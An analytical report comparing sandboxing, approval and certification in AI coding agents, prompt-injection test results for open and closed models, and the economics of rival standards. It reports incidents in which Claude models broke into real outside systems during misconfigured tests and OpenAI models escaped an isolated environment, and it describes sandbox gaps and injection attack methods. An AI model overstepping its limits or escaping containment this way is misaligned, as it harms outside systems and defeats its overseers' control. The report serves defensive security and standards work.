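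The products also have different rules for reading files. A sandboxed command in Claude Code can read almost any file on the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless someone blocks access to them. Each domain the command is allowed to contact adds to the risk, because the command could send what it reads there. OpenShell lets the agent read only the folders on its lists, so it can't read a payroll file elsewhere on the machine, even if no one thought to block it.

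If a component of Claude Code's sandbox is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default, though administrators can make it stop instead. Codex on a Mac won't run a command if it can't enforce the sandbox policy, and OpenShell won't start without a basic set of file restrictions. Anthropic's default keeps the product working on more machines, which matters for a tool that individuals install themselves. But it is a poor default for a company that believes it has made the sandbox mandatory, because commands can still run outside it.

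### "Approval" can mean three things

A standard might require "approval for access to new network destinations", and all three products could claim to comply.

OpenShell blocks the connection and shows it to an operator, who may not be the agent's user. An approved destination stays open until someone deletes the sandbox, so NVIDIA advises operators to review each request carefully.

Claude Code usually requires the user's approval before a command can reach a new domain. The user can allow the domain for the current session or save the choice for later ones. In auto mode, a second model instead reviews the command together with the addresses it needs, and any approved addresses stay open only while that command runs. In the mode that bypasses permissions, commands can reach new domains without review unless someone has locked or blocked them.

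Codex also prompts the user for approval by default, but a company can send these requests to a reviewer model instead. The reviewer checks for data leaks, attempts to find credentials, and destructive actions, and it must refuse anything it rates as a critical risk. If the review itself breaks down, the action doesn't go ahead.

These approaches are hard to rank. A security specialist probably judges an unfamiliar domain better than a busy developer, but she may not know why the agent needs it. Fatigue from repeated prompts doesn't affect a model, but an attacker can try to fool it. A standard that distinguished between these approaches would have to specify who approves requests, how long an approval lasts and what happens if nobody answers.

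Companies can narrow the gap through their own settings. OpenAI says its staff use Codex under an administrator's policy that keeps the agent in its sandbox. The policy lets the agent connect to expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, which is close to how OpenShell works. Anthropic lets administrators do much the same with Claude Code.

### One sandbox inside another

A company can use the alliance's tools and still run the frontier labs' agents. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, Claude Code and Codex run unmodified inside OpenShell, which records every connection it allows or denies. The company can then apply the same OpenShell rules to several agents, whoever made their models.

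However, the inner and outer sandboxes can interfere with each other. Claude Code's Linux sandbox has to create a user namespace, which gives a group of programs a separate set of accounts and privileges. OpenShell stops programs inside it from creating user namespaces because attackers can use them to break out, so Claude Code's sandbox probably can't start inside OpenShell on Linux. OpenAI reports a similar problem with Codex in Docker containers, and advises letting the container provide the isolation and switching off Codex's sandbox.

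That is sensible if the outer boundary is strict, but it loses some of the finer rules, such as the protection for Git hooks. Anthropic offers a mode that keeps Claude Code's sandbox running inside a container, but warns that it "considerably weakens security". A standard that required both the vendor's sandbox and an outer one would therefore be hard to meet on some machines. This is the closest these designs come to a technical conflict. It results from how Linux isolates programs, so two open-source sandboxes could have the same problem.

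### One policy in two systems

The shop's owner wants a simple policy. The agent may read the whole code repository but write only to its `checkout` folder. It may reach two domains, the repository's host and the payment service. It must ask before it spends money.

The table shows this policy written for Codex and for OpenShell. Both versions also need a few lines that let the agent read ordinary system files.

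| Rule | Codex | OpenShell | Does the meaning carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | `"." = "read"` for the project folder | The repository's path in the `read_only` list | Yes |
| Write to one folder | `"checkout" = "write"` | The folder's path in the `read_write` list | Yes, with some care |
| Reach two domains | Network enabled, with `"allow"` for each domain | An entry listing each host and port, and the programs that may connect | Partly |
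| Ask before spending | A prompt for tools that carry a "destructive" label | No direct equivalent | Mostly not |

The file rules are easy to translate. OpenShell makes the agent's working folder writable by default, so the shop should start the agent in `checkout` rather than at the top of the repository. Exceptions inside a folder are harder. In Codex, the shop could add `"**/*.env" = "deny"` to hide settings files, which often contain keys. OpenShell sorts paths into a read-only list and a read-write list, so the simplest solution in OpenShell is to keep those files outside the repository.

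Codex's network rule applies to any command in the sandbox, while OpenShell ties each destination to particular programs. NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox enforces per-binary network access* explains that a connection goes through only if the destination and the program match the same entry. With OpenShell, the shop could let Git reach the repository's host and only the refund program reach the payment service. A script hidden among the tests could then contact neither directly. Someone translating the policy from Codex to OpenShell has to decide which programs to list for each destination, and the per-program limits are lost if the policy is translated back.

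OpenShell also needs a third domain because the whole agent runs inside the sandbox and must be allowed to contact the service that hosts its model. Codex applies its profile only to the commands the agent runs, and the harness contacts the model from outside the sandbox. An auditor who counted domains might conclude that the OpenShell policy was looser, although it covers more of the agent.

The opposite problem arises with MCP tools. Codex's profile doesn't govern them, so a tool running on the shop's computer could contact an address on neither version of the list. If the same tool ran inside OpenShell, the network rule would apply to it.

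Neither product has a setting for spending. Codex always asks before using a tool whose maker labelled it destructive, and it may ask about tools labelled as having side effects. If the payment tool's maker left out these labels, the shop might never see a prompt. A command that contacts the payment service directly wouldn't trigger one either, because the policy allows that domain. "Ask" could also mean asking the reviewer model, which the owner may not have intended.

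In OpenShell, the operator approves new destinations, and the payment service is already approved. The shop can add rules for individual web requests, such as allowing payment lookups and refusing refunds. By default, OpenShell logs requests that break these rules but still forwards them, so the shop has to switch it to blocking. But then the agent can't spend at all, which is stricter than having it ask first.

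Claude Code comes closer to what the owner wants, because its permission rules cover MCP tools. The shop could write a rule that always asks before the refund tool runs, however the tool's maker labeled it. Having the payment service enforce the limit would be safer still, since the service has the refund amount and can reject the refund whichever sandbox the agent runs in.

### What an outside assessor could certify

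Even if the two policies look different, an assessor can test whether the agent can write outside `checkout`, whether a program it starts can reach a third domain, and whether the agent stops when part of the sandbox is missing. The same tests work for Codex, OpenShell and Claude Code, so companies could agree on a common set of tests and keep their own policy languages.

The result would apply only to one version on one kind of machine. According to an example in the Kubernetes documentation, clusters without software to enforce network rules will "silently ignore" them. Two companies could therefore use the same file, and only the one with that software would have the protection the file describes.

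OpenShell has changed similarly. According to an earlier version of NVIDIA's guide, if the Linux kernel didn't support file restrictions, OpenShell would by default log a serious warning and keep running without them. OpenShell now requires basic restrictions, but it may still skip parts of the customer's own file policy unless the customer chooses the strict setting, so a certificate should also record that choice.

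Some controls let an assessor check future sandboxes as well as present ones. An administrator can configure a Kubernetes cluster to reject any agent sandbox without gVisor, and Kubernetes gives the error message that a rejection produces. Google Cloud's *Enable Agent Sandbox on GKE* requires gVisor in Google's managed service. Google is outside the alliance, but it uses the same vendor-neutral design as member companies and adds a rule that outsiders can easily verify.

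The assessor should also find out who can loosen the rules later. Administrators can require Claude Code's sandbox and stop Claude from retrying failed commands outside it. But Claude Code combines the company's entries with the developer's own for several lists, so a developer can add readable folders or allowed domains unless the administrator locks those lists too. A certificate based only on the company's settings could miss those additions.

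She can't certify that the person approving requests reads them, or that an allowed domain is trustworthy, so a label such as "runs in a sandbox" would mean little to a buyer. Although it would be less impressive in an advertisement, a statement that commands can't write outside one named folder, in one named version on Linux, would be far more useful.

### Anthropic's wrongly connected test environments

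A good sandbox also fails if someone connects it to the wrong network. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environments to the internet. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, OpenAI's models first had to escape an isolated environment.

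In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

Two safeguards failed together. Telling a model that it is in a simulation doesn't cut off its access to real systems, so the network should have blocked that access. The models should also have stopped when the evidence pointed to real targets. The network is easier to fix, because engineers can test a connection before each run, but nobody can be sure how a model will respond to an ambiguous situation.

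Defaults can make such mistakes less likely. Hawk, the platform the research group METR uses for its own tests, denies outbound traffic from the agent's environment by default and keeps the keys for the model outside it. If an engineer forgets a setting, the test probably won't work, and people will notice quickly. An environment that starts with internet access can appear to work while the agent is reaching real systems. The default doesn't protect against an engineer who opens the wrong connection on purpose, so an independent check, which the SAFE draft also suggests, would still be worthwhile.

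### The record of open and closed enforcement code

NVIDIA argues that more people can inspect and repair open controls. If that makes a large difference, open enforcement code should have a better security record than closed code, but the public evidence doesn't show whether it does.

Closed products often rely on open code for enforcement, as Claude Code does for its sandbox. Few products have both entirely closed enforcement code and publicly known failures, so there is little to compare.

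The known failures don't clearly show whether open or closed sandboxes are safer. The address filter that failed in Claude Cowork was Anthropic's own code, but a new open-source filter might have had the same flaw. Anthropic's test environments failed because of a configuration mistake, which could happen with any sandbox.

Vendors on both sides have also tightened loose defaults. OpenShell, which is open, used to run without file restrictions on some machines. In Claude Code, which is partly closed, a project's settings file could until recently override a user's ban on commands outside the sandbox. Both companies documented the change, and there is no public evidence that either earlier default caused harm.

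A fair comparison would need the number of serious flaws in each product, how widely people used it, how hard attackers tried and how long repairs took. Counts of published flaws would mislead, because independent researchers can find and publish flaws in open code, while the maker of closed code can repair some flaws without disclosing them. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone inspects it carefully. Superuser's article mentions the XZ backdoor, malicious code that an attacker slipped into a widely used open-source compression tool.

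Open code has the advantage that a customer can check specific claims about it without statistics. OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's reviewer model along with the harness, so the shop can read which actions the reviewer should refuse before letting a model approve anything. The shop would still have to test whether the reviewer follows that policy.

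## Do open-weight models need different security rules?

Most security rules for agents can be the same for open-weight and closed models, because sandboxes, tokens, approvals and logs work with any model. Rules that rely on the model's host have to differ. A developer that publishes weights cannot check who runs them, monitor how they are used or take them back, so a standard has to assign those duties to someone else or leave them undone. Whether a model is open is a poor guide to how easily an attacker can hijack it. In prompt-injection tests from 2026, the most resistant models were closed, but some closed models did worse than open-weight ones.

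### Controls that depend on the host

If the online shop's agent uses a closed model through the developer's own service, the developer can check who the shop is, watch its requests for signs of abuse and close its account. The developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and replace the model after finding a weakness. If the shop downloads an open-weight model instead, it gets none of these safeguards from the developer.

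Account checks can cover how a customer uses the model as well as who the customer is. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), approved organisations at first used OpenAI's cyber models mainly on systems they owned or had permission to test. OpenAI then began letting approved security vendors use one in products for their customers. A licence for downloaded weights could contain similar conditions, but the developer could not see whether users followed them.

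Many users of open-weight models rent them from a hosting company, which can take over some of the developer's role.

| Control | Closed model on its developer's service | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the shop's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | Developer | Hosting company | The shop, for its own staff |
| Monitoring for abuse | Developer, across all its customers | Hosting company, across its own customers | The shop, for its own traffic |
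| Suspension | Developer | Hosting company, but the customer can go elsewhere | The shop can stop its own agent, and no outsider can |
| Filters around the model | Developer | Hosting company, if it offers them | The shop |
| Updates | Developer replaces the model | Developer publishes a new version and the host installs it | Developer publishes a new version and the shop installs it |

Monitoring is the security measure that weakens most when each company runs its own copy of a model. If a thief sends slightly different malicious emails to 500 shops, a developer that serves all of them might notice the pattern, while a shop that hosts its own model sees only one odd email.

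Account checks and suspension mainly protect other people from a malicious user. An honest shop loses little without them, but a criminal can avoid them by running the model at home. Filters and updates also protect the shop itself, so a shop that hosts its own model has to supply them or go without.

The remaining controls act on what the agent tries to do, so sandboxes, approvals and limited tokens have the same effect whoever hosts the model. Logging is nearly as independent of the model, because the harness can record every tool call. But frontier providers usually don't show users a model's raw reasoning, as Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* An organization that runs its own model could log that reasoning too.

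### How often attackers hijack each kind of model

In an early government comparison from September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre within NIST, compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents using the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

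The American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, so CAISI was comparing countries rather than open and closed models, as the Trump administration's AI plan had directed. The models are also more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence of how the models a shop could download now would perform.

CAISI found a smaller difference in July 2026, when it tested GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the agents worked in a simulated office where the testers had hidden instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones.

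The automated test covered only one attacker goal and one way of delivering the attack, which is a narrow basis for a ranking. The closed models also had their providers' filters switched on, while CAISI added none to the open-weight models because someone who hosts them gets none by default. This is a fair comparison of what customers receive, but it can't show how much of the difference came from the models themselves.

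The centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The newest comparisons come from companies and universities.

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, both closed models. The rate for the open-weight Kimi K2 was 4.8%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that attackers hijacked every model at least once.

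Three tests from autumn 2026 cover newer models:

- Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, gave an automated attacker up to 150 tries at each of 100 tasks. The attacker wanted an unrelated and usually harmless action, so a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, and the only closed models they tested were Google's, without the usual outer defences.
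- Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, used the same prewritten attacks on every model, with three attempts per task. The attacks asked for results that looked legitimate but were wrong or harmful. In one banking example, the payment went to the right recipient but rose from 50 to 51.
- PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security vendor's leaderboard, covers 22 models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor based its attacks on ones it had found in the real world.

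The table shows how often the attacks succeeded. The figures from Gong and colleagues come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated agent tasks, and cover attacks that tried to cause an error.

| Model | Weights | Kurakin and colleagues | Gong and colleagues | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 13% | Not tested | 4.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Closed | 69% | 10.9% | Not tested |
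| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Closed | 97% | Not tested | 22.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | Not tested | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Not tested | 32.4% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 95% | 16.4% | 31.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 99% | 27.6% | 37.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open | 99% | 32.2% | Not tested |

The most resistant model in each column is closed, so a company that cared only about prompt injection would probably choose one of the best closed models. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also closed, did worse than the open-weight Kimi K3 in both tests that included Sol. On PromptArmor's full leaderboard, attack success rates against closed models ranged from 2.4% (Gemini 4 Carbon) to 91.4% (xAI's Grok 4.5). Every open-weight model in the table falls well inside that range.

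The ranking also depends on what the attacker wants. When Gong and colleagues used attacks that sought harmful results on the same AgentDojo tasks, the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 5.7%, lower than the rates for all three open-weight models in the table. Reasoning settings may also affect the ranking, because they turned reasoning off for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek but set it to low for the others. In the competition's follow-up tests, Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning than without it.

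### Openness, effort and age

Open-weight models often do badly in these comparisons for reasons unrelated to the release of their weights. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which attacks on models that write compliance documents succeeded 84–90% of the time against three open-weight models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. The open-weight models were old and small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of openness from the effects of size and age. The gap between the two closed models was also larger than the gap between GPT-4o and any of the open-weight models.

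Comparing models from the same developer removes some of this confusion. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that malicious instructions in outside material succeeded 32.8% of the time against OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which was substantially less safe overall than the closed GPT-5.2. The study attributes the gap to safety training. That is plausible, but GPT-5.2 was also newer. It came out in December 2025, when gpt-oss had already been available since at least September.

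Resistance to attack can vary widely between one developer's models even when the weights stay closed. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted the automated attacker on 3% of tasks, about as poorly as the open-weight models, while the newer Gemini 4 Argon resisted it on 87%. On PromptArmor's leaderboard, the attack success rate fell from 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But a newer model is not always safer. The rate rose from 31.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 50.0% for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro.

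Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack, which could easily have been due to chance. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar science scores, but attacks on the Gemini model succeeded almost twice as often. The researchers concluded that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

Developers can also train open-weight models to resist prompt injection, although the results so far are mixed. In Gong and colleagues' language tasks, ordinary attacks succeeded only 3.2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B, an open-weight model trained specifically for this purpose, but attacks designed to elicit plausible errors succeeded 36.7% of the time. The model evidently learned to reject the more obvious attacks.

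A model responds to an email the same way whether or not its weights are published, but publishing them gives attackers an exact copy to practise on, with no provider to notice hundreds of failed attempts. Attackers can also use methods that need access to the weights, although Kurakin and colleagues cite evidence that these work less well on larger, newer models.

Practising on an open-weight model helps an attacker less against a strong closed one. None of the competition's successful attacks on the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while attacks that worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. So the danger is greatest for anyone running the same open-weight model the attacker practised on. None of the tests above measures this effect. To measure it, researchers would have to compare attacks on the same model with and without access to its weights.

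### The case for different rules

Someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. CAISI mentions abliteration, a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests, and treats its own misuse tests as a lower bound because it tried only prompts. Misuse may not require removing the safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without an obviously malicious framing.

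A developer also cannot recall published weights. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. Moonshot could have responded with a filter that covered every user while Kimi K3 was only a hosted service, but after the release it could protect only its own service.

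The leading closed models were better at the same attack, and the most capable completed it in six or seven of ten attempts. But the testers had switched off the providers' filters, which stay on for the public. People who favour different rules would say this supports their argument, because a provider can offer a more dangerous model if it controls who uses it and how.

Supporters of a single rule can reply that stricter rules for open-weight agents would burden the online shop without stopping criminals. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that advanced cyber ability would "almost certainly" become available worldwide, partly because open-source alternatives keep improving. If so, defenders have to prepare for attackers with such models no matter what rules honest users follow.

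That is a good argument against a rule for operators, but it doesn't address the developer's decision to publish. A delay of a few months could give companies time to repair their software. Because a developer can't repair every copy after release, it is reasonable to expect it to test more before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service, which it can still change. This rule would apply once, to the developer, and wouldn't require a special sandbox for the shop's agent.

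### The case for one rule

Every model in these tests sometimes followed an attacker's instructions. Even Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model Kurakin and colleagues tested, failed on 13% of tasks within 150 tries and on 34% when the attacker had about twice as many tries. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that effective defences should probably not rely on strengthening the model alone. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from directing it. Rules that assume the model will sometimes fail can be the same for all models.

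Red Hat argues that securing agents is mostly a software problem, since the harnesses, sandboxes and ordinary applications around the model are all software. CrowdStrike (2026), another alliance member, offers some evidence that this software matters. When it used the same class of models to look for flaws in code, a generic setup produced nearly 80% false alarms and its own harness produced about 20%. But CrowdStrike sells security products, and these figures measure accuracy rather than resistance to attack.

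Owning a copy of the model also has security benefits. The shop can test a version and keep using it, so updates don't change the agent's behaviour without warning. It can try thousands of attacks on its own copy without breaking a provider's terms, and it can keep its customers' data in-house. It can also carry on working if a service refuses its requests, as Hugging Face did. CrowdStrike uses open-weight models for some of these reasons but also works with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company like that would have to follow two sets of rules if they depended on the type of model.

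These arguments have limits too. If a malicious email changes a permitted refund from $50 to $51, the outer controls probably won't catch it. The model's own judgement then matters, and models differed widely in the tests. Keeping a fixed version also means keeping its weaknesses. A shop that still used Gemini 3.6 Flash, or an equally weak open-weight model, would have missed the improvement in Gemini 4 Argon.

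Owners also learn less from inspecting weights than from inspecting code. They can read a sandbox's rules to see which addresses it allows, but nobody can read billions of parameters and predict which email will fool the model. Having the weights mainly lets owners test the model more thoroughly. A small shop is unlikely to run these tests itself, so it depends on others to run them and publish the results.

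### Dividing the duties

A standard could use the same text for open-weight and closed models when it covers sandboxes, credentials, approvals, logs and spending limits. It could also use one prompt-injection test for every agent, as long as the assessor tests the version, settings and filters the shop actually uses. If an agent does badly, the shop should give it less authority, whether its model is closed or open-weight, for example by requiring approval for every refund.

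Whoever runs the model as a service should check access and monitor for abuse. A company that hosts GLM would then have the same duties as OpenAI. If the shop runs its own copy, it should control which employees can use the model and watch its own logs, but a standard can't make up for the missing outside supervision. In an open letter from August 2026, OpenAI asked frontier AI companies to make agents' identities traceable and accountable. But the developer of a downloaded model can't do that for agents it never sees, so the operator would have to.

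The developer of an open-weight model should announce serious weaknesses and publish a corrected version, and each operator should have a deadline for installing it. The developer of a closed model can install the correction itself, but it should tell customers when the model changes, because their earlier test results may no longer apply. Anyone who retrains a model, including a supplier that builds its product on someone else's weights, should test it again.

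OpenAI's October blueprint already divides duties by role, so this approach should be acceptable to at least one frontier lab. But a three-person company that downloads a model would be host, deployer and user at once. It could run a sandbox, but it probably couldn't test new models, maintain filters and install corrections on schedule. Such a company would be safer renting an open-weight model from a hosting company that accepts those duties in its contract.

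## When do rival standards stay apart, and when do they lower the bar?

Rival standards stay apart when neither side gains enough from connecting them to cover the full cost itself. They lower the bar when suppliers can pick a lenient standard and buyers can't tell it from a strict one. Economists have modelled both problems since the 1980s, with examples such as telephones, computers and timber labels. The first problem mainly threatens rules that two companies must share, such as MCP's message format, while the second mainly threatens rules that each company applies privately, such as those for a sandbox.

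### Network effects and the firm that refuses

A product has a network effect if each user benefits when more people use it or something compatible with it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, describe a direct kind, as with telephones, and an indirect kind, as when a popular computer attracts more software. MCP has the indirect kind, because each new harness that supports it gives tool makers another reason to support it too. A sandbox has very little of either. If no other shop used the online shop's sandbox, it would get less testing but otherwise work the same.

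In their model, a buyer will pay r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product is worth to that buyer without a network, y is the number of users the buyer expects its network to have, and v(y) is the value of a network that size. Buyers have to guess y before they buy. If they all expect one firm to win, they will pay more for its product, and that can make it win against an equally good rival.

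An invented example shows why the winner might then refuse to make its product compatible. Suppose two firms have no costs, the keenest buyer would pay 10 without any network, each extra unit on the market lowers the price by 1, and v(y) = 4√y. If buyers expect the first firm to take the whole market, it sells about 12 units and earns 142, while the second sells nothing. If the products are compatible, the firms share one network, and each sells about 9 units and earns 81. Total profit rises to about 161 and buyers' gains more than double, but the first firm earns 61 less.

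Katz and Shapiro find more generally that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility even when it would benefit society, and that small firms tend to favour it even in some cases where it costs more than it is worth. A common standard needs the consent of every firm that adopts it, so the first firm in the example could block one. One firm can build an adapter alone, so the second would do so if it cost less than 81. The second firm could also pay the first 70 to accept a common standard, and both would come out ahead.

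Anthropic gave MCP away, although this theory seems to predict that it would have kept the protocol to itself. One likely reason is that Anthropic earns its money by selling access to its models, which become more useful with every tool they can reach. In the theory, each firm sells only one product, so this motive doesn't arise. A lab might be less willing to give away something it charges for directly, such as a service that hosts whole agents.

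A coalition can also be too willing to standardise. Katz and Shapiro point out that when only some firms make their products compatible, they have no reason to consider the sales that outsiders lose. If members of the Open Secure AI Alliance adopted an identity format that only their own products could read, they might profit but leave customers as a whole worse off.

### Fighting over a standard or agreeing on one

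In *Choosing How to Compete*, Besen and Farrell (1994) describe how each firm must first decide whether to fight to make its own technology the standard or accept a common one and compete within it on price and quality. Sometimes all the firms prefer the same kind of competition. When they disagree, either side may get its way.

Timing matters because switching gets harder once people have built on a format. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, show that the first users to move to a new standard suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. Everyone may therefore wait even if the new standard is better, an outcome they call excess inertia. New users may also do the opposite and rush to the new standard without considering the harm to those left on the old one.

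Companies can try to agree on a standard in a committee before anyone commits to one, or one company can move first and hope the others follow. Farrell and Saloner (1988) compare these methods in *Coordination Through Committees and Markets*. As Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006) summarise the result in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, committees are more likely to reach a valuable agreement but usually take longer. A mixture of the two methods is likely to do better than either alone. MCP is roughly such a mixture, since Anthropic published it first and a shared foundation took it over later.

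Converters can also connect products, as can users who support several systems at once, according to *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011). The drafts that let a SPIFFE identity serve as proof in OAuth are converters, and they let both groups keep what they have built.

### A game with two groups

Suppose the alliance's members and the frontier labs have each built products around their own format for an agent's identity. Each group can keep its format, switch to the other's or support both. Each group gains 10 if their products can work together. Switching costs 6, and supporting both costs 4. The table gives the alliance's result first and the labs' second.

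| | Labs keep theirs | Labs switch | Labs support both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alliance keeps its own** | 0, 0 | 10, 4 | 10, 6 |
| **Alliance switches** | 4, 10 | −6, −6 | 4, 6 |
| **Alliance supports both** | 6, 10 | 6, 4 | 6, 6 |

An outcome is stable if neither group can do better by changing its choice alone. A complete split is unstable here, because either group could raise its payoff from 0 to 6 by supporting both formats. Two outcomes are stable, and in each, one group supports both formats while the other does nothing. Each group would rather the other did the work, so both may delay even though they agree that a connection is worthwhile.

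The result changes with the size of the gain. In the next table, the cheapest way to connect the products still costs 4.

| Gain to each group | What is stable | Is that the best joint result? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | One group pays for the connection | Yes, once they settle who pays |
| 3 | Both keep their own format | No, they forgo a joint gain of 6 that would cost 4 |
| 1 | Both keep their own format | Yes, a joint gain of 2 isn't worth 4 |

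A split lasts when connecting the two standards would cost more than either group alone would gain. The split is wasteful if that cost is less than their combined gain. For example, if the connection costs 4 and each group would gain 3, both would benefit from paying 2 each. They could share the cost through a Linux Foundation project, with both sides contributing engineers to one converter.

A single standard wins if supporting two formats becomes too expensive. If supporting both cost 8 and switching still cost 6, the stable outcomes would be those in which one group switches. The cost of supporting both could build up slowly, because a company switches once but has to maintain and test a second format every year. At 4 a year, it would reach 8 by the second year, more than the cost of switching.

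The benefit of connecting two security standards also depends on which details the conversion keeps. It is smaller if an OpenShell policy loses its per-program limits when converted for Codex, or if a converted identity document no longer names the person who requested a payment.

### Shopping for a friendly body

Companies can often choose which body approves their work. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, explain that a company wants the most lenient body whose approval users will still believe. A more lenient body is more likely to approve a proposal, but its approval persuades fewer users.

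Chiao and colleagues set out a simple version. Users gain a + b + c from adopting a standard, and they adopt it if they expect the total to be at least zero. Everyone knows a, the proposal's apparent strength. Only the body that examines the proposal learns b, its hidden quality. The last term, c, is the value of any concessions the sponsor makes to users, such as free use of its patents. The body approves the proposal if

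a + b + c + απ ≥ 0,

where π is the sponsor's profit, which falls as it concedes more, and α is the weight the body gives to that profit. A body with α = 0 cares only about users.

Suppose b is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10, and the sponsor makes no concessions. Users who know nothing more will reject a proposal with an apparent strength of −2. If a body approves it whenever b is above −6, b averages 2 in the cases that pass, which is just enough to persuade users. The sponsor then has an 80% chance of approval. A friendlier body would approve the proposal more often, but users would ignore its approval.

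A weaker proposal, with an apparent strength of −4, needs an average b of 4. Its sponsor must go to a body that approves only when b is above −2, which lowers the chance of approval to 60%. If the sponsor makes a concession worth 1 to users, it can use a slightly friendlier body and raise that chance to 70%. The concession is worthwhile if it costs less than a seventh of the sponsor's profit. A proposal with a strength of 1 needs no outside approval.

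The model predicts that sponsors with weaker technologies choose stricter bodies and concede more, so competition between bodies doesn't necessarily drive every sponsor to the most lenient one. But even a believable approval doesn't guarantee that users are better off than they would be with no standard. In the −2 example, the approved versions range in value to users from −8 to 8, so about half would leave them worse off.

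For agents, this could mean that the most popular products get the weakest outside checks. Customers already want a famous lab's agent, so the lab may need little more than a lenient auditor. The Joint Commitment it signed at the White House does not specify which standard the auditor must use. An unknown start-up has more reason to seek a strict certificate, although a large company also has more to lose from a public failure.

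Chiao and colleagues tested the prediction on nearly 60 standards bodies in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They gave each body up to four points for sponsor-friendliness, based on whether it was a special-interest group, admitted only companies, decided by majority vote and was founded after 1995. They also scored the concessions it required on patents and disputes. The two scores had a correlation of −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to require fewer concessions, as predicted. Bodies that required free patent licences averaged 0.6 points for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the others.

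This is decent support for the model, but it doesn't show that friendly bodies produce insecure standards, because neither score measures security. The sample also includes only bodies that survived long enough to have a website. The pattern was weaker in fields with fewer bodies, as an extension of the model predicted. When choice is limited, a strict body may have to ask for less to attract strong sponsors, and a friendly one may have to demand more to make weak proposals acceptable. The average body in the sample had about 14 others in its field. Agent security probably has fewer, so the pattern is less reliable there.

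The argument also depends on users knowing how strict each body is. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole show in *Certifying New Technologies* (2005) that a body certifies effectively only if it gives enough weight to users' interests. If the shop's owner sees two badges and can't tell which body cares more about users, the stricter badge won't bring a supplier extra sales, so the supplier will choose the easier one.

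### Hidden quality and weak links

Buyers often can't see how secure an agent is. In *Competing Environmental Labels*, Fischer and Lyon start with the same problem for products whose environmental quality buyers can't see. Without a label, a firm that spends money on improving its product can't charge more than a firm that doesn't, so no firm improves. A label helps only if people understand it, and Harbaugh, Maxwell and Rousillon observe that consumers are often unsure what standard a label represents.

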